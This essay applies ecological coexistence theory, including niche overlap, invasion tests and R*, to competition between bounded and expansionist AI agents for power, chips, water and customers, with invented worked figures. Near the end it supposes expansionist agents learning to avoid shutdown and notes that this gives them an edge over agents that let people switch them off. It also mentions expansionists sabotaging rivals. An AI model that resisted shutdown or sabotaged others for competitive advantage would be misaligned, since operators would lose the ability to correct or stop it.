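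The shortage has hit cheap devices hardest. IDC expects manufacturers to ship about 180 million phones priced below $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. It expects iPhone shipments to fall by only 2.8% in 2027, compared with 15.8% for Android phones. One likely reason is that Apple secures its memory 12 to 24 months in advance. The shortage would badly affect a bounded agent that runs on cheap phones, but it might barely affect another with identical needs and a long supply contract.

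An agent can reduce its need for new hardware by running a smaller model that uses less memory, or by using the hardware its owner already has until that hardware fails. Neither helps an expansionist agent much, because it still needs hardware for its next copy.

### Land, water and waste heat

The supply of land is nearly fixed. In *The Limits to AIs*, Bardi expects AIs to rely on solar power and to compete with people mainly for land for the panels. He thinks 30% to 40% of the Earth's ice-free land is too cloudy or too far from the equator to be good for solar panels but is decent for people, so people might keep it. The estimate is rough, and current data centres don't follow this pattern. The world's largest cluster is in Northern Virginia, close to Washington, because operators also want customers, cables and an existing grid. Rents in Abilene, Texas, where an eight-building AI campus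 is nearing completion, have risen by almost 50%, according to Kern, though other things may have contributed. Such increases benefit local property owners and hurt renters.

Agents compete for water within a region, since a full reservoir in Oregon doesn't help during a drought in Texas. IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections* mentions local concern in places such as Corpus Christi, which has had persistent severe droughts. Data centers can switch to closed-loop cooling, which recirculates water and can use as little as a tenth as much, but Tuvel notes that it needs more electricity. An agent that saves water this way therefore competes more with everyone else who needs power. Outsiders can seldom check how much water a site uses. The Texas grid operator asked the developers of more than 400 projects for permission to publish their individual figures, but only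 six had agreed by early December 2026, according to KEDT.

All the electricity a computer uses ends up as heat. This heat is already an engineering problem inside data centres. The IEA compares the heat from one advanced server rack to the output of 30 domestic gas boilers. The effect on the planet is negligible so far. Data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, an average of about 55 gigawatts, which is roughly one two-millionth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. If that use doubled every five years, as the IEA expects it to do between 2025 and 2030, it would pass 1% of absorbed sunlight in a little over 70 years. The extra heating would then be similar to that from all the carbon dioxide people have added to the air so far. Solar panels on the ground would add less heat, because the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. Fourteen doublings in a row are unlikely, but an agent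 with no stopping point would eventually reach this limit if it stayed on Earth.

### Money and customers

Capital is rivalrous because an investor can't lend the same dollar twice. The largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and the IEA expects a further 75% increase in 2026. Five of them now invest more than the world invests in producing oil and gas. Data centres have become too expensive for these companies to fund from their own balance sheets, so the companies borrow in the same markets as everyone else. The supply of capital can also shrink quickly. A stock market crash would leave existing power stations in place but might remove the funding for new ones.

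An agent that earns more than it costs to run needs customers but not investors. Most AI systems today depend on human customers. Agents can partly share these customers, since one person can consult two agents about the same question, but a person can spend each dollar and each hour of attention on only one thing. At present, many agents can gain customers at once. The IEA says that major model providers reported three times as many active users and five times as much revenue as a year earlier. Once most people use AI, an agent will gain customers mostly by taking them from other agents.

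Losing customers may be more dangerous for a bounded agent than losing electricity. An agent that keeps one town's water records uses very little electricity and could pay more for it. But it has only one contract, and if an expansionist agent wins that contract with a lower bid, the bounded agent loses the income that pays for its electricity.

### Software and knowledge

An agent that copies a program or learns a proof leaves the original intact. If someone publishes a way to halve the energy a task needs, every agent can use it. Bounded and expansionist agents could share a library of software without competing over it.

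The owner of a program can make it scarce for others by keeping it secret or charging for it, even though copying it costs almost nothing. Some knowledge, such as a tip about tomorrow's share prices, loses its value when others have it. More importantly, running a copy still takes chips and power, so even with free software, an expansionist population can grow only until it runs short of something that is not free.

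### Calculating niche overlap

Niche overlap puts the inventory into a single number between 0 and 1. Let *b* be the rate at which bounded agents use a resource and *e* the rate at which expansionists use it. Then, summing over the limiting resources:

overlap = Σ(*b* × *e*) / √(Σ*b*² × Σ*e*²)

The top line grows when both types lean heavily on the same resource. The bottom line scales the result so that two types with identical patterns of use score 1. Here is an example with invented use rates:

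| | Grid power | Chips | Human custom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Expansionist | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Product | 16 | 8 | 4 |

The products add up to 28. The squares add up to 21 for the bounded agents (4 + 1 + 16) and 129 for the expansionists (64 + 64 + 1). The overlap is 28 / √(21 × 129), or 0.54. If the expansionists build their own power supply, their rates become 0, 8 and 1, and the overlap falls to 12 / √(21 × 65), or 0.32.

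The formula above simplifies a measure that the ecologist Peter Chesson uses for animals that share several foods. His *Ecological Niches and Diversity Maintenance* gives each resource a weight that depends on its value to the consumer, the level it reaches when nothing eats it, and how fast it regrows. Other things being equal, a food that regrows quickly counts for less. The simplified formula weights all resources equally. If chips deserved four times the weight of the other two resources, because factories take so long to build, the overlap in the first example would be 0.59.

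Multiplying all the expansionists' rates by ten leaves the overlap at 0.54, because the measure compares patterns of use and ignores total amounts. It therefore cannot show how much of each resource is left. An overlap of 0.54 is also not enough to determine whether both types persist, since that also depends on how well each can grow on the resources it gets.

The use rates must be on a common scale, such as the percentage of the available supply that each type uses. Changing only the units for power, to ones a tenth of the size, would turn 2 and 8 into 20 and 80 and raise the overlap to 0.98.

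### How the number can mislead

Analysts often list resources that limit neither type of agent, which distorts the measured overlap. Suppose both types also use open-source software at a rate of 8. Adding that column raises the overlap from 0.54 to 0.72, although neither type can deprive the other of software. If instead only the bounded agents use a plentiful resource at that rate, such as public weather data, adding it lowers the overlap from 0.54 to 0.27, although they face as much competition as before. Listing an agent's budget alongside the power and chips it buys causes a similar problem because it counts the same use twice.

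Shared inputs further upstream are easier to miss. An expansionist with its own gas plant no longer uses the grid, but it may burn the gas that the grid's power stations need. We can include this by splitting grid power into wires and gas, and giving the bounded agents a rate of 2 for each and the expansionists a rate of 8 for each. The overlap is then 0.63 before the expansionists build their own plant and 0.49 afterwards, when they use no wires but the same amount of gas. Leaving gas out gave an overlap of 0.32 after the plant was built, which made the two types look further apart than they were. Memory is a real example, because an agent on a phone and an agent in a data centre may never use the same machine or socket, but both depend on the same wafers. In Bardi's hopeful future, AIs move into orbit for the sunlight, but even then they may still want to mine the Earth.

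Overlap also changes, sometimes within months. The Texas pause gave developers a new reason to generate their own power, and within a year IDC's worst case for phones looked optimistic. Overlap can rise as well as fall. Suppose the expansionists in the example have built their own power supply, but now need more income to buy chips and start pursuing human customers at a rate of 8. Their overlap with the bounded agents rises from 0.32 to 0.77, well above its original level. Anyone who relies on a low overlap should therefore say when they measured it and what must stay the same for it to remain low.

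## Testing whether each kind can grow when it is rare

Niche overlap does not take into account how well each type grows on what the other leaves. The invasion test does. For two types, it has four steps:

1. Let one type, the resident, live alone until its numbers settle.
2. Introduce the other type, the invader, in numbers too small to affect the resident or the resources.
3. Check whether the invader increases on average, over a period long enough to include good times and bad.
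4. Start again with the roles swapped.

If each type increases when rare, the two coexist stably. If only one does, it displaces the other. If neither does, whichever type settles first keeps the other out.

The test starts from rarity because, as Johnson and Hastings argue, fluctuations will eventually reduce any population far below its usual numbers. A type of agent might lose most of its instances to a faulty update or a jump in electricity prices. The test is also fairly simple to apply. The invader is too scarce to affect anything, so the tester only needs to know what conditions the resident has created.

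Passing the test is enough to establish that two competitors can coexist if each type's growth per individual slows as its numbers rise. This condition excludes an Allee effect, in which a small population shrinks where a large one would grow. Even then, a positive growth rate gives a rare species only some chance of recovering, because a handful of individuals can die out by chance (Barabás, D'Andrea and Stump, 2018, *Chesson's coexistence theory*).

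A bounded type that does not copy itself can pass the test only if customers and operators would start more instances when few are running.

### Solving the three-resource example

We can apply the test to the invented example of power, chips and human custom with a model that the ecologist Robert MacArthur published in 1970. We use the version in *On the Consequences of the Interdependence of Stabilizing and Equalizing Mechanisms* (Song, Barabás and Saavedra, 2019). A type's growth rate is its total intake from all the resources minus its losses, which are the intake it needs just to replace the instances that stop running.

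Let B and E be the numbers of bounded and expansionist instances, in thousands. As before, the bounded type uses grid power, chips and human custom at rates of 2, 1 and 4, and the expansionist type uses them at rates of 8, 8 and 1, but these rates are now per thousand instances. Suppose 1 unit of each resource is available when nobody uses it, all three resources renew at a rate of 1, and losses are 2 for the bounded type and 4 for the expansionist type.

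With every resource untouched, the bounded type takes in 2 + 1 + 4 = 7 and has a surplus of 5 after losses. The expansionists take in 17 and have a surplus of 13. These surpluses shrink as instances use up the resources. A thousand expansionists would lower power by 8, chips by 8 and custom by 1, which would cost the bounded type (8 × 2) + (8 × 1) + (1 × 4) = 28. The bounded type costs the expansionists the same amount. By the same method, each thousand bounded instances lower their own type's growth by 21, and each thousand expansionists lower theirs by 129. These numbers are the competition coefficients, and they give two equations:

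growth of the bounded type = 5 − 21B − 28E

growth of the expansionist type = 13 − 28B − 129E

Expansionists on their own stop growing at E = 13/129 = 0.101, or about 101 instances. A few bounded instances introduced at that point grow at 5 − 28 × 0.101 = 2.18. Bounded instances on their own stop growing at B = 5/21 = 0.238, or 238 instances, and a few expansionists introduced at that point grow at 13 − 28 × 0.238 = 6.33. Both rates are positive, so both types persist.

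The bounded type succeeds because the expansionists leave it most of the customers. The expansionists use about 81% of the power and chips but get only 10% of the business from humans, and a newcomer earns most of its income from human customers.

To find where the two types settle together, set both growth rates to zero and solve:

B = (5 × 129 − 28 × 13) / (21 × 129 − 28²) = 281/1,925 = 0.146

E = (21 × 13 − 28 × 5) / 1,925 = 133/1,925 = 0.069

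The bounded type passes the test but ends up with 146 instances, 61% of the 238 it had alone. The table adds three variations, also with invented numbers.

| Case | Bounded growth when rare | Bounded instances alone | Bounded instances beside expansionists | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.18 | 238 | 146 | 61% |
| Expansionists generate their own power | 4.08 | 238 | 217 | 91% |
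| Bounded type's losses rise to 4 | 0.18 | 143 | 12 | 8% |
| Bounded type's losses rise to 5 | −0.82 | 95 | 0 | none |

In the second case, the expansionists no longer use the grid. Their surplus is 8 + 1 − 4 = 5, their coefficient on themselves is 65, and the coefficient between the types is 12. When rare, the bounded type therefore grows at 5 − 12 × 5/65 = 4.08, and the expansionists grow at 5 − 12 × 5/21 = 2.14. The bounded type settles at (5 × 65 − 12 × 5) / (21 × 65 − 12²) = 265/1,221 = 0.217.

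That result is probably too favourable to the bounded type, because private power adds nothing to the expansionists' growth in the model. The expansionists' numbers fall from 69 to 37 under this arrangement, so they would be unlikely to choose it. If the private plant added a fixed 2 to their surplus, the bounded type would keep about 83%.

In the last two cases, bounded instances are harder to sustain, perhaps because an operator retires them more often. At losses of 5, the surplus is 7 − 5 = 2, and growth when rare is 2 − 28 × 0.101 = −0.82. The expansionists therefore exclude the bounded type, which could have kept 95 instances running on its own. At losses of 4, the bounded type can still grow when rare but keeps only 12 instances out of 143.

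### What happens if the bounded type stops

The equations let both types grow for as long as resources allow, so they leave out the main feature of a bounded agent. Suppose the people who run the bounded instances in the original case want 100 of them and no more. The expansionists then settle at (13 − 28 × 0.1)/129 = 0.079, or 79 instances. The bounded type could still grow at 5 − 21 × 0.1 − 28 × 0.079 = 0.69 if anyone wanted more instances, so it stays at 100 and loses nothing, as it would with any limit below 146. Only a bounded type that would otherwise have grown to 238 suffers the full 39% loss.

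Stopping does not make it harder for the bounded type to recover either, provided that it holds back only when it is numerous. Its growth rate when rare depends on its surplus, on the 28 and on the expansionists' 129, but not on its own 21. If its operators are also slow to restart instances after a collapse, it will grow more slowly when rare than the calculation suggests.

Two other assumptions limit what the example can show about real agents. The first is that resources renew quickly compared with changes in population. An hour of chip time or a megawatt-hour does, but chips and power stations do not, so the model describes competition for existing capacity, not a building boom. The second is that intake from different resources can be added together, which implies that plenty of customers could make up for a lack of electricity, even though an agent can't run without power.

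### Stabilizing and equalizing

*Mechanisms of maintenance of species diversity* (Chesson, 2000), the best-known account of why species pass or fail the test, divides the mechanisms that help species coexist into two kinds. Stabilizing mechanisms make each species limit its own growth more than its competitor's, for instance because the two eat different foods. Equalizing mechanisms reduce the difference in average fitness, meaning how well each species as a whole does in the shared environment. They can make coexistence easier, but without some stabilization they only slow the weaker species' decline.

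For two species, niche overlap measures how little stabilizing there is. In MacArthur's model, average fitness is the surplus divided by the square root of a species' coefficient on itself. Coexistence requires that

overlap < (fitness of type 1 / fitness of type 2) < 1 / overlap

If the overlap is 2/3, for example, two species can coexist as long as neither is more than one and a half times as fit as the other. If the overlap is complete, the fitter species excludes the other. Chesson writes in his later account that a fitter species harms another only to the extent that they overlap.

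In the original example, the bounded type's fitness is 5/√21 = 1.09 and the expansionists' is 13/√129 = 1.14, a ratio of 0.95. This is well within the limits set by the overlap, 0.54, and its inverse, 1.86. When the bounded type's losses rise to 5, its fitness falls to 2/√21 = 0.44 and the ratio falls to 0.38, below the lower limit of 0.54. This matches the earlier result because the inequality is the invasion test written in another form.

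A subsidy for the bounded agents' electricity would be equalizing, because it offsets a disadvantage without changing what the two types compete for. A cap on the expansionists' total power use would be stabilizing, because it restrains them more as they become more numerous. The subsidy may therefore need adjusting whenever the expansionists improve, whereas an effective cap leaves some power that they can't use.

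Some rearranging of the equations gives the share of its solitary level that the bounded type keeps:

share kept = (1 − overlap × expansionist fitness / bounded fitness) / (1 − overlap²)

If the two are equally fit, this simplifies to 1 / (1 + overlap). At an overlap of 0.54, two equally fit types would each keep 65%, only slightly more than the 61% in the example. As overlap approaches 1, the share each keeps approaches half. A bounded type that would otherwise fill the available space needs either low overlap or a clear advantage to keep nearly all of it.

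Studies have found that pairs of species differ widely in how easily they should coexist. Barabás and colleagues describe measurements of long-lived plants in five North American grasslands, with an average overlap of 0.29 and an average fitness ratio of 1.5. Pairs with these values should coexist easily. Freshwater algae in laboratory vessels were more evenly matched, with ratios below 1.3 for all but one outlier, but their overlaps were at least 0.65, and only about half of the species should coexist. A study of annual plants in California predicted that most pairs would not coexist, but it measured competition at a single time and place, so it would have missed any coexistence that depends on changes in the weather.

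### Why the two terms are hard to separate

Song and colleagues show that a regulator could seldom change overlap and fitness separately. In MacArthur's model, supplies and losses affect only the fitness ratio, but the rates at which species use resources affect both overlap and the fitness ratio. Changing one while the other stays fixed requires combinations of parameters that are unlikely to occur in nature.

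The example has the same problem. When the expansionists left the grid, the overlap fell from 0.54 to 0.32, and the ratio of bounded to expansionist fitness rose from 0.95 to 1.76. According to the formula for the share kept, the change in overlap alone would have raised the bounded type's share from 61% to 74%, and the change in fitness alone would have raised it to 98%. Together they raise it to 91%, less than the change in fitness would alone, so the improvement can't be sensibly divided between them. Song and colleagues conclude that the terms describe the combined effects of the underlying processes and are not themselves causes.

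The confusion has led some ecologists to conclude mistakenly that very similar species can coexist easily, since they have similar fitness and should need only a little stabilizing. If two species differ by a small amount *d*, their fitness ratio generally moves away from 1 in proportion to *d*, while their overlap falls only in proportion to *d*². At a difference of 0.1, the disadvantage to overcome is on the order of 0.1, and the stabilizing effect is on the order of 0.01. Unless two species are exactly alike, they must therefore differ substantially to coexist stably. In a small population, chance may matter more than a slight advantage and delay the exclusion of the weaker species.

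The same reasoning suggests that a developer cannot protect a bounded agent by making it a version of an expansionist one that uses slightly fewer resources. The two would compete for nearly the same chips, power and customers, and a small advantage would probably be enough for the expansionist to displace the bounded agent.

Barabás and colleagues object to how freely ecologists have used the decomposition, partly because its terms have two meanings. In a later version of the theory, which covers any number of species, stabilization is the average of the species' growth rates when rare (after scaling to make them comparable), and each species' advantage is the difference between its own rate and that average. An average of 10 could come from two species that both grow at 10, or from one that grows at 21 and another that shrinks at 1. Only the first pair coexists, so high stabilization does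 not guarantee coexistence.

They also warn against treating competitive advantage as a fixed trait, because it depends on both the rivals and the conditions. Neither criticism undermines the invasion test, but they are reasons to report each kind's growth rate when rare, and the resource use behind it, before summarizing the results in terms of stabilizing and equalizing effects.

### More than two types

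Real markets will contain many types of agent, and with three or more types the test can wrongly predict either coexistence or extinction. Barabás and colleagues construct a case in which three species persist together, yet the first seems to fail the test. This is because the second can drive out the third when the first is removed, and the first cannot invade the second alone. The first can recover as long as the third is still present. A bounded agent might likewise depend on a third type, perhaps a security service that restrains expansionists. Testing the bounded agent against expansionists alone would then wrongly predict its extinction.

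The opposite error can occur when three species beat one another in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors. Each can invade the one it beats, but when all three are together, their numbers may swing more and more widely until one species disappears. Clark and colleagues describe a recent theorem for the simpler cases. It uses a diagram of every combination of species that could settle without the others, with an arrow wherever an invasion would turn one combination into another. If the arrows never form a loop, all the species coexist exactly when every incomplete combination can be invaded by at least one of the missing species. If the arrows do form a loop, the sizes of the growth rates matter as well as their signs.

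The list quickly becomes unmanageable, and current methods work poorly beyond a few dozen species. Pairwise tests are still useful as a first approximation. Clark and colleagues cite work in which predictions from simple pairwise comparisons agreed closely, though not perfectly, with more demanding criteria, even in very complex systems.

### Choosing among tests

Clark and colleagues advise ecologists to start with their question and then choose a measure that fits it and the available data. They discuss four measures, and the table shows each one applied to two versions of the invented example.

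| Question | Measure | Bounded losses of 2 | Bounded losses of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the bounded type return from near zero? | Growth rate when rare | 2.18 | 0.18 |
| How fast do both types recover from a small disturbance? | Return rate | 1.93 | 0.18 |
| How much worse can conditions get? | Rise in the bounded type's losses before exclusion | 109% | 4% |
| How long will both types last? | Expected time to extinction | Needs a model with chance events | Needs a model with chance events |

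A yes-or-no result would put both versions in the same class, but the other figures show that the second would recover from a small disturbance about eleven times more slowly than the first and would not survive a slight increase in losses.

Time to extinction may be the most useful measure for someone who only needs the bounded agents to last for, say, 20 years. It can be estimated even when population sizes never settle. It also accounts for chance, which the equations leave out and which strongly affects a population of 12. When competitors tend to return to a stable equilibrium, the expected time to extinction rises exponentially with the size of the community, so random births and deaths can often be ignored in large populations.

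Large swings in conditions weaken that protection. Clark and colleagues report models in which more variable conditions raised growth rates when rare but shortened coexistence. A bounded type could therefore do well in the invasion test and still be likely to vanish during a long run of bad years.

The test is also hard to run properly on real populations. An experimenter could withdraw most of the bounded agents from one region and watch whether they return, but a failure might reflect that year's power prices and not a general weakness. A recovery could also mislead if the developer kept sending in new instances paid for by profits elsewhere, since the region would appear to support the bounded agents when they actually depended on that subsidy. Clark and colleagues recommend comparing several models, carrying measurement uncertainty through to the result, and checking predictions against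 data not used to fit the model. For agents, that could mean estimating the coefficients in one region and using them to predict what will happen in another, with the prediction made before the expansionists arrive there.

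## Comparing how little each kind can live on

The three-resource example needed a figure for each type's effect on the other, which we can usually get only by watching the types compete. When a single resource limits both types, we can instead study each one alone and find the lowest level of the resource at which it just replaces its losses. Ecologists call this level R* (read "R-star"). The ecologist David Tilman made it central to his resource-ratio theory in the early 1980s. The theory predicts that the type with the lowest R* will displace the others, even if it grows slowly.

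### Deriving R*

A population grows faster when more of a resource is available, but only up to a point. A common formula for this is

growth = g × R / (h + R)

where R is the amount of the resource still available, g is the maximum growth rate, and h is the half-saturation level, the amount of resource at which the type grows half as fast as it can. If the type also loses a fraction m of its population in each period, it holds steady when growth equals losses:

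g × R / (h + R) = m

g × R = m × h + m × R

R* = m × h / (g − m)

If g is no larger than m, the type has no R*, because it shrinks however much of the resource there is.

For AI agents, R* would be the lowest income or computing power at which operators, or the agents themselves, still replace the instances that stop. The loss rate m would be the share of instances that stop each month because someone shuts them down or a newer model makes them obsolete. An agent could therefore have a low R* because it needs little money or computing power to run, or because people rarely switch it off.

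Here is an example with invented numbers, in which growth and losses are monthly rates.

| | Expansionist | Bounded |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum growth, g | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Half-saturation level, h | 10 | 1 |
| Loss rate, m | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| R* | 2.5 | 1.0 |

Suppose the supply is 100 units and each unit of population ties up one unit of the resource. On their own, expansionists grow to 97.5 and leave 2.5 units unused, while the bounded type grows to 99 and leaves 1.

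If a few bounded instances arrive among established expansionists, 2.5 units of the resource are available. The bounded instances grow at 0.4 × 2.5/3.5 = 0.29 a month and lose 0.2, so they increase and push the available resource down towards 1.0. At that level, the expansionists grow at only 1/11 = 0.09 a month, less than half of what they lose, so they die out. Their high maximum growth rate does not help them because there is never enough of the resource left to reach it.

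Enlarging the supply does not help them either. With 200 units, the bounded type would grow to 199 and still leave 1. *Competitive exclusion* holds for any number of species on one resource, as *A new proof of the competitive exclusion principle in the chemostat* (2017) sets out, provided that no two have the same R*, which it calls the break-even concentration. (A chemostat is a stirred vessel that receives fresh nutrients at a steady rate and loses liquid at the same rate.)

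The winner in this example is frugal, but its population is not bounded, because customers or operators keep starting more instances until the resource runs short.

This rule can still hold when a type adds to the shared supply, as an agent would by building power stations and selling the surplus. Lerch, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *How public can public goods be?*, modelled microbes that make a nutrient and leak some of it to neighbours that make none. The type with the lowest R* still won. Producers won if they gained more from the nutrient they kept than they lost by making it. They then became so numerous that less of the nutrient was left in the water than before, and the neighbours that lived on the leak died out. A bounded agent that plans to live on an expansionist's surplus power could die out in the same way if the expansionist's growth uses up the surplus.

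### Why fast growers lead at first

R* predicts which type wins once the resource is scarce. Before that, the type that grows faster has the advantage. In the example, the two types grow equally fast when 5 units of the resource are available. Above 5, the expansionists grow faster, and below 5, the bounded type does.

Suppose both types start with 1 unit of population and nearly all of the resource supply is unused. At first, the expansionists double about every month and the bounded type about every three and a half months. After eight months, the expansionists have grown to about 93 units and the bounded type to 4. The resource is now scarce, and the bounded type's share of the population slowly rises. It overtakes the expansionists after about 40 months, and after about 80 months only 1 unit of expansionists remains.

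Growth during a boom is weak evidence that one kind of agent will displace the other. In the eighth month, expansionists make up 96% of the population, and an observer might reasonably conclude that they had won. But the boom may continue. If people keep adding chips and power faster than agents can use them, the resource never becomes scarce and the lower R* never matters.

Shikano, Kurihara and Toda (1990), in *Trade-Off between Interspecific Competitive Ability and Growth Rate in Bacteria*, found a similar pattern in two species of bacteria. When they moved the mixed culture to fresh food every 12 hours, the slower-growing species died out. When they moved it every three days, both species persisted, probably because the bacteria had time to run short of food, which reduced the fast grower's advantage.

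Which of two species wins can also depend on whether nutrients are plentiful or scarce. Siegel, Baker and colleagues (2020), in *High predictability of direct competition between marine diatoms under different temperatures*, grew two species of algae together at 17 temperatures between about 9°C and 35°C. With plenty of nitrogen, *Phaeodactylum tricornutum* had the advantage below 18.8°C and *Thalassiosira pseudonana* above it. When nitrogen was scarce, the switch came at 25.3°C. At 22°C, for example, *T. pseudonana* had the advantage when nitrogen was plentiful, but *P. tricornutum* had it when nitrogen was scarce. The growth of each species on its own predicted these results well.

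### What a cap changes

Suppose the bounded type stops growing at a population of 30 and draws only enough to replace its losses. On its own, it leaves 70 units of the resource unused. A few expansionists would grow at 70/80 = 0.875 a month, far above their losses of 0.2, so they can enter. They stop growing when their population reaches 100 − 30 − 2.5 = 67.5, leaving only 2.5 units available.

The 30 bounded units persist because, at 2.5 units of the resource, they could grow at 0.29 a month and need only 0.2 to replace their losses. If an accident halved their number, they would recover in about eight months. Both types can therefore grow when rare, and they coexist stably on a single resource.

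The bounded type survives because it is frugal, and its cap of 30 leaves enough of the resource for the expansionists to survive too. Raising its half-saturation level from 1 to 4 makes it less frugal and raises its R* to 4.0. The expansionists again reduce the resource to 2.5, where the bounded type grows at only 0.15 a month and loses 0.2, so it dies out even with its cap. If it is frugal but has no cap, it excludes the expansionists, as before.

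Even a high cap leaves enough of the resource for expansionists to enter, as long as it is below 97.5. A cap of 98 would leave only 2 units, too few for them to enter.

The size of the expansionist population also depends on whether the bounded type reduces its intake when it reaches the cap. If it kept taking in as much as it could and wasted the excess, its 30 units of population would use the same amount as 43 economical units. The bounded type would still persist, but the expansionists would settle at about 55 instead of 67.5.

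The competitive exclusion principle does not rule this out, because it assumes that a population keeps growing whenever it has more than it needs, and a capped population does not. *Competition between phytoplankton and bacteria* (2012) proves more generally, for several kinds of growth, that every species that can hold steady at the lowest subsistence level persists and all the others wash out of the vessel. In the capped example, that level is 2.5, and the bounded type can hold steady there because of its cap.

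This comparison assumes that the types affect each other only by using up the resource. As Siegel and colleagues note, the R* prediction ignores direct interference. An expansionist that can sabotage a bounded agent, or persuade its supplier to stop supplying it, can eliminate it without having a lower R*.

### When frequent losses favour the fast grower

R* depends on the loss rate, so the same two types can change places when losses rise. The table uses the invented example again.

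| Monthly loss rate, both types | Expansionist R* | Bounded R* | Type with the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.3 | Bounded |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 1.0 | Bounded |
| 0.3 | 4.3 | 3.0 | Bounded |
| One third | 5.0 | 5.0 | Neither |
| 0.35 | 5.4 | 7.0 | Expansionist |
| 0.4 | 6.7 | None | Expansionist |

The ranking reverses at a loss rate of one third. Above that rate, the bounded type uses so much of its slow growth to replace lost instances that it needs a richer supply than the expansionists do. At 0.4, it cannot replace its losses at all. A cap would not save the bounded type, because the expansionists would still reduce the resource to a level at which the bounded type shrinks.

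If new models quickly make old ones obsolete, and each type of agent has to rebuild its population on every new model, the loss rate is high and fast growers have the advantage. Frugal agents do better when models are replaced slowly. A regulator who tried to restrain expansionist agents by frequently shutting down every type might therefore harm the bounded ones more.

The two types may also have different loss rates. If the bounded type still loses 20% of its instances a month, but the expansionists learn to avoid shutdown and lose less than 1/11 (about 9%), the expansionists' R* falls below 1.0. They then exclude the bounded type, with or without a cap, even though they are no cheaper to run. The bounded type would also be excluded if operators retired more than 29% of its instances a month while expansionist losses stayed at 20%. An agent that lets people switch it off is therefore at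 a disadvantage against one that does not, unless someone is equally willing to restart it.

### How well the prediction has held up

The simplest prediction is that one limiting resource supports one species. Reeves (2004) cites experiments and theory from 1958 to 1980, including a 1980 paper by Hansen and Hubbell, which found that at most one species survives on a single nutrient fed steadily into a well-stirred vessel, whatever the flow rate or nutrient concentration.

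Predicting which species survives is a harder test. *Competition and nutrient kinetics along a temperature gradient* used the growth of two algae on silicate, which both need, to predict which would win at each temperature. It predicted that *Asterionella formosa* would displace *Synedra ulna* below 20°C and that *Synedra* would win above 20°C, and the experiment confirmed both predictions. The result also shows that a species' R* depends on its conditions, as Gause's *Paramecium* would suggest.

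Reviewers have disagreed about how often such predictions succeed. Miller and colleagues examined 1,333 papers that cited Tilman's work and found that few contained a well-designed test. Gallego and Narwani (2022) report in *Ecology and evolution of competitive trait variation in natural phytoplankton communities* that about 75% of the tests supported the theory. Miller and colleagues counted eight experimental papers in favour of R* and five against.

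Wilson and colleagues, who knew some of the unfavourable studies at first hand, disputed that count in *Is There Really Insufficient Support for Tilman's R* Concept?* (2007). They concluded that 12 of the 13 papers supported the prediction and that the thirteenth did not meet the conditions for a proper test. They also pointed to many more supportive experiments on microbes and aquatic life. Of 25 phytoplankton studies, 23 gave strong support.

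Miller, Burns and colleagues (2007), in *Evaluating support for the resource-ratio hypothesis*, replied that their review had also found that most of the sound experiments supported the hypothesis. They were concerned that most tests took place in laboratories or small experimental vessels, with freshwater algae and similar organisms, and that researchers had hardly tested the predictions about supply and consumption. So the evidence is strong for small organisms in a stirred vessel with one scarce nutrient, but much more limited elsewhere.

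Gallego and Narwani tested the prediction outdoors. They filled 16 tubs with water from a Swiss lake, including its natural algae. For ten weeks they kept some tubs short of nitrogen, some short of phosphorus and some short of light, and gave the others a balanced supply. They then isolated seven species and measured the R* of each in the laboratory. Species with a lower R* for the scarce resource generally increased their share of the community. But this was largely due to one species, *Desmodesmus armatus*, which also came to dominate the tubs with a balanced supply. The result is encouraging, but seven species are too few to establish that R* works well in natural communities.

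The R* of *D. armatus* also evolved during those ten weeks, or about 70 generations. A ranking of agents could change much faster, because a software update can reduce what an agent needs, and an expansionist may be able to copy a bounded agent's frugal design.

Small differences in R* can matter, and species that seem tied on R* may differ in their use of another resource. In *Stable coexistence of equivalent nutrient competitors through niche differentiation*, Burson, Stomp and colleagues (2019) grew a mixed community of North Sea algae in two chemostats, one short of nitrogen and one short of phosphorus. They then isolated the two most successful species and measured how far each could draw the nutrients down.

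| | *Cyanobium* | *Nannochloropsis* |
|---|---|---|
| R* for nitrogen (micromoles per litre) | 4.85 | 5.43 |
| R* for phosphorus (micromoles per litre) | 0.23 | 0.22 |

*Cyanobium* and its close relatives made up 83% of the nitrogen-limited community, as their lower R* would predict. In the phosphorus-limited community, the two groups each made up 48%. When Burson and colleagues started the two species at ratios of 50 to 1 and 1 to 50, both mixtures ended in stable coexistence, whereas the shares of equal competitors should have drifted at random. The species probably coexisted because they absorbed different colours of light. The experiments had no replicates, because each one takes months and needs costly equipment, but the two opposite starting points make chance a less likely explanation.

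Someone who had measured only phosphorus would have expected the two algae to be interchangeable. Likewise, two agents that break even at the same electricity price could depend on different customers.

### Two limiting resources

When two resources are scarce, each type has an R* for each resource, and coexistence no longer requires a cap. Tilman's two conditions for coexistence are that a different resource limits each type and that each type consumes relatively more of the resource that limits it.

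Suppose agents need both power and chips. The figures here are invented, and R* now means the amount of a resource that must remain unused for a type to replace its losses.

| | R* for power | R* for chips | Power used per instance | Chips used per instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Expansionist | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

With a supply of 33 units of power and 34 of chips, the two types settle at 10 instances each. Together they use 30 units of each resource, leaving 3 units of power and 4 of chips available. Chips limit the bounded type, which needs at least 4 units available, and power limits the expansionists, which need at least 3.

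Each type limits its own growth more than the other's. If a few extra bounded instances appear, they use mostly chips, so unused chips fall below 4 and the bounded type shrinks back. If extra expansionists appear, they use mostly power, so unused power falls below 3 and the expansionists shrink back too.

If the types swapped their rates of use, each would still need the same minimum amounts, but the balance would be unstable, and whichever type got ahead would drive out the other. For example, extra bounded instances would use mostly power, which would harm the expansionists. As the expansionists declined, they would free the chips that the bounded type needs.

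Even when both of Tilman's conditions hold, coexistence depends on the supply of power and chips. If new power stations raise the supply of power above 63 units while chips stay at 34, the expansionists can multiply until fewer than 4 units of chips are left, and the bounded type dies out. This happens even though there is more power than before, because a limited supply of power had restrained the expansionists. If the supply of power fell below 18 units, the bounded type would exclude the expansionists instead. A policy of abundant electricity could therefore harm bounded agents if chips remained scarce.

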